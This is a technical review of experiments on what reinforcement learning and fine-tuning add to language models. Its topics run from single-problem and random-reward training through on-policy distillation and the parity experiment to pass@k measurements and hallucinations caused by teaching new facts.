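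A small update may also just select behaviour the model already has, which the parity experiment examines directly. Tiny adapters would be expected to succeed in that case, so their success can't show that rewards are a good way to teach a model anything new.

The size of the gap in information says little, however, about how reinforcement learning will scale. Suppose the score rises with the logarithm of compute, $C$:

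$$S = a + b\log_{10} C$$

If rewards supply only a ten-thousandth as much useful information for the same compute, $C$ becomes $C/10{,}000$ and the formula becomes $S = a - 4b + b\log_{10} C$. This lowers the line but leaves its slope unchanged. The line would be flatter only if that fraction shrank during training.

Longer rollouts can have that effect. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, as it roughly did in DeepSeek's training of R1, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope. Pass rates close to 100% also reduce the information per reward, though developers can counter this by using harder problems.

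### One problem and a million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, so the verifier needed only one answer. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave scores of 73.6% and 35.9%.

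The researchers ranked the 1,209 problems by how much the model's success rate on each varied during a full training run, so choosing a problem used the larger dataset. But the result didn't depend on finding one perfect problem, since training on nearly all the others they tried individually also raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more.

One of the best problems was to find the wind speed that would exert a certain pressure on a sail. The dataset's answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Learning that the expected answer is 12.8 therefore gives the model about 4 bits. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 rollouts per step and saw no overfitting on this problem until about step 1,400, after more than a million attempts. All of those rewards depended on the same answer, so together they could convey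 only those 4 bits, plus any information about the required format.

Four bits are too little information to teach a model mathematics, so nearly all of the gain must have come from abilities it already had. Wang and colleagues' tests with other training signals narrow down the possible explanations for how training drew on those abilities. Every run in the table used the sail problem. The entropy loss is a term that encourages more varied output.

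| Training signal | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| Entropy loss alone, no reward | 63.4 |
| Reward for 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8 |
| Reward for 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4 |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0 |
| Reward for a wrong number that the model never gives | 64.4 |

The entropy loss alone, without any reward, produced more than two thirds of the gain. Much of this may come from correcting the format of the answers, which Wang and colleagues found accounts for a large part of the improvement from training on some single problems, and a similar part from training on the full set. Rewarding the right answer added about 11 points. The scores are the best from each run, so they are probably a little high.

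The model soon solved the sail problem almost every time, and after that most groups of attempts gave it nothing to learn from. Its average on the six tests still rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Without the entropy loss, which encourages the model to vary its solutions, it improved little after step 150, so the later gains seem to depend on that variation. By the end, its reasoning on the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

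The effect also extended beyond mathematics. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's score on the easier of two sets of science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. This is some evidence against Ord's worry about breadth, although a change in answer format could easily carry over to science questions.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less. Its MATH500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with the full set. A small Qwen model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 raised its average score by 6.9 points with one problem, 10.5 with sixteen, and more with the full set. A single problem thus worked best when the model had a large unused ability and an easily corrected fault.

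### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 points on MATH500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so that information can account for at most about a quarter of the usual gain on this model and test.

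The gains didn't carry over to Llama or OLMo 2 models, and they largely disappeared on AIME 2025, according to the review in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the MATH500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. It also reports no clear improvement from random rewards on another test, LiveMathBench.

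Prompt format matters here too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it gets without the template.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping in GRPO, which keeps training stable by limiting how much a token's probability can change in one step. They show that clipping leaves a slight push towards whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that this push is strong enough to explain the gains, and attributes them instead to the strength of the model, since a model that is usually right has few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

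Clay and colleagues found that the choice of prompts also matters. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, random rewards hardly improved its score on one mathematics test and lowered it on another. Random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts lowered a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction following stayed nearly the same. Repeating a few prompts apparently strengthens the model's existing tendencies in the prompts' subject, good or bad.

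Memorising test questions can't fully explain the gains, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* also reports them on newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers took versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saved at different points in training and gave each 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards raised the score by more than about half a point on average. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model solved 2.5% of the problems before training with rewards. Correct rewards then added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of midtraining, the starting score was 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points.

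The version from the end of pre-training is the best evidence that a small amount of information can produce a large gain. The problems were new, and training with correct rewards raised its score from 2.5% to over 80%, while random rewards did little. A base model's score can also be a poor predictor of what post-training will achieve. Two other saved versions both scored 3.5%, but the same training with correct rewards raised one to 8.5% at best and the other to 55%.

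The gains from random rewards were erratic. In midtraining, four of the eight runs from the first version ended between 59% and 77.5%. Among later versions, the worst average change was a loss of 11.8 points. Choosing the best of several runs with random rewards would use the test scores to supply the information that the rewards lacked.

In another test, the researchers gave a midtrained version random rewards on prompts with random tokens in place of the question. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction was evidently enough to elicit relevant behaviour, which some runs then happened to reinforce.

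### Scoring every token with a teacher

One way around the shortage of information is to score each token of a rollout instead of only the final answer. In the method described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model supplies the scores. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

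If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is about −2.3. If both give it the same probability, the reward is zero. The average reward is the negative of a KL divergence, so training moves the student towards the teacher in the situations the student gets into. SFT on the teacher's solutions also gives a signal at every token, but the student may never learn to recover from mistakes the teacher doesn't make.

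To isolate the effect of the denser signal, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Training the copy could also use shorter rollouts and smaller batches, so it took 50 to 100 times less compute.

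That saving doesn't include the compute used for the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab interprets the result to mean that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that passing on a known strategy takes little compute. Figures from Qwen's developers show a similar advantage when a strong teacher already exists. The model they tested had already learned from a teacher's solutions.

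| Further training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

Distillation can also extract far more from a single problem. With one randomly chosen prompt and 5,120 rollouts, the student came close to its teacher's score on AIME 2024. The answer to the sail problem could supply only about 4 bits, but a teacher adds information about every step the student takes. That information comes from the teacher's training, which a count of prompts does not include.

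The method can also restore abilities that other training has weakened. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. The researchers then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts. The score recovered to 83%, and the model's recall of the documents rose slightly.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that a teacher helps only if its way of thinking is compatible with the student's and it has abilities beyond what the student saw in training. Scoring higher than the student on tests isn't enough. In successful runs, the two models came to agree on a small set of likely tokens that held 97% to 99% of the probability. The teacher gives one score per token, but many of these scores concern choices on which the models hardly differ, so the signal is less rich than the number of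 scores suggests.

### What carries over to human preferences

Preference labels carry as few bits as right-or-wrong rewards, but RLHF collects them separately from the rollouts it trains on. The reward model, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as the environment for the language model's further training, scores those rollouts. Long rollouts therefore take mostly computer time, and labellers have to read only the responses chosen for comparison. Reusing the reward model adds no information about what people want, just as a million attempts at the sail problem could reveal no more than its answer.

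Low pass rates are less of an obstacle when a model learns from preferences. If a model fails a problem a thousand times, a right-or-wrong reward can't distinguish one failure from another, but a person may still see that one attempt is better. When both responses come from the same model, each is equally likely to be preferred before anyone reads them, so a preference label can carry close to a full bit even if both are bad.

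Mistakes may do more harm, though. On the sail problem, rewarding a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave was worse than rewarding one it never gave, because training could reinforce only answers the model produced. A mistaken preference label for a pair of the model's own responses always favours something the model wrote, so training can reinforce it. The sail result comes from one problem and one small model, but it suggests that errors in preference data won't simply cancel out.

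Researchers could also adapt the random-reward experiments into a control for preference training, by training one model on people's real choices and another on the same pairs with the winners picked at random. Any improvement the two models shared would come from the responses or the training method, and the difference between them would measure what people's judgements added.

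## The parity experiment: reinforcement learning after rare demonstrations

Most experiments with right-or-wrong rewards start from models whose pre-training data outsiders can't fully inspect, so researchers have to infer what the models had already learned. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, avoided this by training small transformers from random weights on a single task. They then took the same saved networks and either continued next-token prediction or switched to reinforcement learning. This comes close to the marginal comparison between $S(n+x, 0)$ and $S(n, x)$, which few other experiments make.

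### Learning parity in one step or in fifty

The task is to find the parity of a string of bits, each +1 or −1. The parity is the product of the bits, so it is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. For the five bits +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the parity is −1. The training data contained short responses, which give only the parity, and worked responses, which give the running product after each bit and so end with the parity. The worked response for this example is +1, −1, +1, +1, −1.

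A network can hardly learn long parities from short responses. Changing any single bit reverses the answer, so knowing 49 of 50 bits doesn't help predict it. A network that has learned part of the rule guesses no better than one that has learned none of it, so gradient descent has no partial success to build on. Theorists believe that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. Memorising the answers is also impractical, because there are about $10^{15}$ strings of 50 bits. Worked responses are far easier to learn from, since each running product depends only on the previous one and the next bit.

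A network trained on 50-bit inputs, with worked responses in three quarters of the training sequences, soon answered correctly under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A network trained with worked responses in only a quarter of the sequences was still no better than chance after about ten million sequences. Tsilivis and colleagues then switched saved copies of this second network to reinforcement learning, with a reward that checked only the final answer. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and responses grew from 1 token to 50. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of the number of sequences used in pre-training, even counting every response the network sampled.

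### How rewards double the odds of a worked answer

The network had learned from the worked responses, even though it guessed when decoded greedily. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled from it instead, it gave a worked answer a quarter of the time, as in its training data, and those answers were right. The other three quarters were short guesses, half of them right, so its overall accuracy was 62.5%.

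Greedy decoding hid this ability. Let $p$ be the share of worked responses. A worked response always begins with the first bit. A short response consists of the parity, which looks like a coin toss to the network and matches the first bit half the time. The first bit is therefore the most probable first token. After writing it, the network either continues or stops, with probabilities

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{2p}{1+p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

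Stopping is more likely than continuing whenever $p$ is below one third. When $p$ is one quarter, the probability of continuing is 40% and the probability of stopping is 60%, so the network writes the first bit and stops. This answer is correct for half of all strings.

The simplest of the three reinforcement learning methods in the experiment, called STaR, samples responses, discards the wrong ones, and trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. All the worked responses survive this filter, but only half of the short ones do. The new share of worked responses is

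$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which doubles the odds of a worked response in every round, from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3.

| Rounds completed | Share of worked responses | Accuracy when sampling | Greedy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 62.5% | a guess |
| 1 | 0.40 | 70% | worked |
| 2 | 0.57 | 79% | worked |
| 3 | 0.73 | 86% | worked |

One round is enough to raise the share of worked responses above one third, and beyond that point greedy decoding always gives a worked answer. If only 1% of responses were worked at the start, passing one third would take six rounds. The other two methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, behaved similarly.

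On this account, reinforcement learning made the network use a method it had already learned from the worked responses, and taught it almost nothing about parity. Preventing the network from stopping before the fiftieth token would presumably have had the same effect without further training. More pre-training on a mixture with a larger share of worked responses would also have succeeded, as the runs with three quarters worked responses show. The advantage of the reward is that it selects the useful part of the data without anyone having to sort the training sequences.

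### The theorems and their simplified setting

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simpler model, a chain of linear predictors with one for each position in the response. From the second position on, the predictors also receive products of pairs of earlier tokens, which they need to compute the next running product.

The first theorem covers pre-training. After a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits, the model gives a correct worked response with probability close to $p$ and a correct short one with probability close to $(1-p)/2$. Greedy decoding is no better than chance if $p$ is below one third and perfect if $p$ is above it. The second theorem covers STaR with a reward that checks every step of a worked response, where the number of rounds needed grows only as $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. Pre-training and reinforcement learning together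 therefore learn parity in polynomial time, unless worked responses become exponentially rare as the strings get longer.

Pre-training has to fail in this simplified model because the first predictor is linear and no linear function of the bits equals their parity, so the model could never learn to give short answers correctly. A transformer can represent parity even with few layers, so the claim that transformers would need too many examples rests on the experiments and on earlier theory about how hard parity is to learn. With 11 or 12 bits, some transformers learned the task from next-token prediction alone, though at 12 bits only one of three did so within 100,000 steps. The extra data that pre-training needed, compared with switching to reinforcement learning, seemed to grow exponentially with the number of bits.

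### Switching too early

Reinforcement learning can't make correct worked answers more likely until the network can produce them. In some runs that switched to reinforcement learning too early, responses grew longer without becoming reliably right. When only 5% of sequences were worked, none of the three methods succeeded reliably if reinforcement learning began after 20,000 steps of pre-training, or about 5 million sequences. All three succeeded more often if it began after 50,000 steps. The same small amount of reinforcement learning can look very efficient or useless depending on when it begins.

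The switch from SFT to reinforcement learning can also come too late. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes of SFT. Training eventually collapsed in the runs that started after 1 and 16 passes. The paper suggests switching after the model has learned the substance of tool use but before it absorbs the noise in its examples.

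### From parity to multiplication and Llama

The doubling rule generalises to other tasks. If worked answers are right with probability $a$ and short answers with probability $b$, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a worked answer by $a/b$. If worked answers were right 60% of the time and short answers 50%, the odds would grow by only a fifth per round. For multiplication of two five-digit numbers, a guessed short answer is right about once in ten billion attempts, so almost all the answers left after a single round would be worked ones.

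Tsilivis and colleagues tested multiplication with GPT-2-sized networks. When a tenth or a quarter of the training examples showed the working, greedy accuracy stayed near zero during pre-training, then rose to about 100% with reinforcement learning in most settings. In the hardest case, where the numbers had seven digits and a tenth of the examples showed the working, the networks never learned from the worked examples, and reinforcement learning failed too. Someone who saw only the greedy scores might conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the successful networks to multiply.

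The researchers also fine-tuned a pre-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters on half of GSM8K, after removing the working from 95% of the solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a copy fine-tuned with all the working. Reinforcement learning on the other half of the problems soon closed the gap, even when it began after a single pass of fine-tuning. The model then became more accurate than the copy, and its solutions no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues think the model was by then drawing on its pre-training, so the parity mechanism accounts for only the first part of the gain. Similar tests on MATH are harder to interpret because they used Llama models that had probably already been trained heavily on that dataset.

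Reinforcement learning needed few samples here but a lot of computation. On the same eight GPUs, fine-tuning on GSM8K took an hour and a half, while most reinforcement learning runs took 31 to 35 hours.

Whether large models improve in the same way depends on what their pre-training data contains. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the web includes correct worked examples of even very hard tasks, if perhaps only a few. This is plausible for school mathematics but harder to check for anything new. If they are right, reinforcement learning only has to find the right method among those a model already has. Researchers have tried to test this by giving models many attempts at each problem.

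### Success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses to a problem is correct. For a problem with pass rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves in 2% of attempts has a pass@128 of about 92%. Benchmarks report the average over all their problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%. Researchers call this sharpening because the model becomes more reliable on some problems but can't solve any new ones.

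Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt at problems in mathematics, coding and questions about images, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, models fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that their base models could not.

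With enough attempts, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, so luck explains little of its success there. The same crossover appeared on coding tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing.

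*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, from a test that cost about three dollars. Reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 on mathematics problems by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more of the problems within 64 attempts.

### Why a falling pass@k can hide new successes

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what this means. Reinforcement learning usually samples about eight responses to each problem. If one of the eight is right, the pass rate is probably around one in eight, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model use fewer kinds of solution and so lower pass@256 on other problems.

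They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs. On two difficult benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight responses were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Since there were no correct responses to reinforce, training presumably helped by making the usual wrong answers less likely. A model whose pass@k falls may therefore still have learned to solve new problems. The fall could also come from too much training on problems the model could already solve.

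### Evidence for new abilities

Controlled experiments can show more, because the researchers know what data the model was pre-trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

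On problems of the same length as those in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not produce such gains. The pre-training problems had at most 10 operations, so the model had learned to carry out longer calculations than those in its pre-training data, using kinds of steps it already knew.

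Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training covers heavily, while the positive results come mostly from tasks that base models do badly. ProRL, a 2025 project in prolonged reinforcement learning, reported large gains on artificial reasoning puzzles. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, models learned to combine functions in ways their base models couldn't. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a similar result for Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could use more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures.

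Models don't always combine skills, though. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on problems that needed two mathematical skills they had practised separately. The models often solved more than 69% of problems involving one skill but mostly failed when a problem needed both. When a problem required a strategy they hadn't practised, their accuracy usually stayed near zero. Practising combinations appears to help. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the chains with more tries.

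In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning would produce new strategies in an unfamiliar arithmetic that used a code in place of the usual numbers. Half the problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and half asked for the starting number. They taught copies of a small Qwen model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random. All three solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards model at about 50%, while the model taught both strategies learned which one suited which problem and exceeded 95%. Practising harder problems also made the models more accurate at the strategies they knew, but neither of the models taught a single strategy invented the other.

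### Agents that search

This may be different for agents that use tools, because an agent can use the result of one search to decide on the next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first. With 64 attempts at each question, the base model answered 77 correctly at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning on 200 training questions answered 81, and a version fine-tuned on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions answered 73.

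The evidence that reinforcement learning expanded the model's range is weak. The model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The difference between the two trained versions is clearer, with nine questions that only the reinforcement learning version answered and one that only the fine-tuned version did. So on these questions, reinforcement learning preserved the model's range better than fine-tuning.

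*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts are few, and Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only after many more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a new method solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a version trained with GRPO solved. Both of those models gave its correct solutions a very low probability, so the base model would rarely have written them, though three problems are a small sample.

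The dispute is partly about terminology. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking whether training changes which behaviours a model can reach in practice. On this view, rewards create new abilities only when combined with search, interaction or new information.

### How often the model has to succeed

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a model can reach also depends on the training budget. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but after the key has failed twice, it is better to try another tool. They controlled how often the pre-training data showed this switch.

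When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, most runs learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made the switch rarer because the key kept earning rewards. With four to eight times the budget, however, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level, so the failures with the smaller budget did not show that the behaviour was unlearnable at that level.

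They could predict whether a run would succeed by calculating, before training, how many of GRPO's groups of attempts were expected to contain at least one successful switch. A run had an even chance of learning the behaviour with about 35 such groups, a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80. A second success in the same group added little. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256.

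The figure of 35 applies only to this puzzle and training method, but the principle explains why the parity network needed so little reinforcement learning. Because a quarter of its responses included the working and were correct, almost every batch contained successes to reinforce.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested how much pre-training must prepare a model for later reinforcement learning by varying how often their models saw word problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The pre-training data contained only the simplest problems in that setting. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the new setting when these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

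Midtraining is the usual way to add such preparation. Zhang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning at equal compute, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. By their formula, one reinforcement learning problem took as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of midtraining, because the model had to write and learn from six long responses. The model was most reliable on problems of the same length when most of the compute went to midtraining and a little to reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it did better with a modest amount of midtraining and the rest of the compute on reinforcement learning. That combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

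*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement learning on real mathematics problems, using a billion-parameter model pre-trained on 50 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics. When reinforcement learning started after only 4 billion tokens, it raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%, although some runs that started this early failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pre-training made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger, but quadrupling the model's size did not.

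They also found that reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly to the base model but slightly lowered it after SFT, and they suggest that SFT causes sharpening. SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw sharpening in mathematics after reinforcement learning without a separate SFT stage. A rise in pass@32 is weak evidence of new abilities, because it can occur on problems the base model could already solve. For example, if training raises a problem's pass rate from 0.5% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 15% to 81%.

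Demonstrations can be the better choice when there are enough of them. Bansal and colleagues got higher single-attempt scores from reinforcement learning than from SFT when they had one worked solution per problem, but SFT alone gave the best pass@8 and pass@32 when they had about 23. Training on several different solutions to the same problem evidently taught the model methods that it did not find through its own attempts.

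## Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

The networks in the parity and word-problem experiments improved by using or recombining steps they had already learned, but a model can't learn isolated facts this way. If it has never come across a person's date of birth, it can produce the date only by luck, so reinforcement learning would almost never have a success to reinforce. A demonstration gives the date, which makes SFT the natural way to add a fact after pre-training. But knowing one person's date of birth doesn't help with the next person's, so every fact needs its own example.

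### Training on answers the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how learning new facts affects the facts a model already knows. They asked a model simple factual questions many times, each time after a different set of worked examples. They classed questions it always got right as highly known and those it never got right as unknown, with two categories in between. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers with different proportions of unknown facts.

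The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown answers, it made more mistakes on other questions, roughly in proportion to how many it had learned. It did best when training stopped after it had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in newer models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy, and its last column covers highly known facts that were not in the training set. Attention layers pass information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and are thought to store many facts.

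| Weights trained | New facts (%) | Known facts in training (%) | Other known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |

When all weights were trained, accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. The model gained about 7,600 facts. A model that reliably knew more than about 50,000 facts of the same kinds would lose more than it gained if it forgot 15% of them.

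Most of this loss was avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts alone for one pass and froze a copy. They then trained on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{frozen}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

This method resembles the drift penalty in RLHF, but with the two models in the opposite order. It cut the fall in accuracy on the other known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. Accuracy on the other known facts was 91% with this method, compared with between 78% and 84% when penalising changes to the weights instead or training only a LoRA adapter.

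Ordinary instruction data reduced factual accuracy less than a training set that was half unknown facts. After SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the model's accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. SFT with the penalty raised it to 85.2%.

### Why new facts damage old ones

A common explanation is that SFT on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model which country each of a set of made-up places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the facts it was taught, even when there were a million. Learning a million facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on other known facts by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, regardless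 of the number of facts taught.

If the model had simply learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. The test isn't quite decisive, because a model could learn to guess only about things that look like place names. But the damage also increased as the names became more realistic. With 10,000 facts, the drop was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 for names with two tokens replaced by parts of an identifier, 7.2 for names with one replaced, and 10.3 for realistic names. Even before fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the more damaging names were more similar to those of real cities.

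Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that links a vector $k$ for each place to a vector $u$ for its country. When the model takes a small training step on a new place in country $a$, its score for country $y$ as the location of an old place changes by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap a good deal, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's prediction for Milan towards Greece. The vector for a random identifier hardly overlaps with Milan's, so learning the identifier's country leaves the prediction for Milan almost unchanged.

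*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that errors rose most when every training example of a particular type of fact was new. This mattered more than the overall share of new facts, so just counting unknown examples, as Gekhman and colleagues did, can miss much of the risk. The errors also spread to other tasks with similar wording. Dang and colleagues attribute them to the model paying less attention to the name in the question and relying too much on the words around it.

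### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

These experiments count errors on questions the model used to answer correctly. A model can also invent answers to questions it could never answer, and the obvious remedy for this separate problem is to train it to admit ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with SFT by replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Longer training then no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model still answered. The method requires finding out which questions each model can't answer, because an "I don't know" example that is accurate for one model could teach another to deny knowledge it has.

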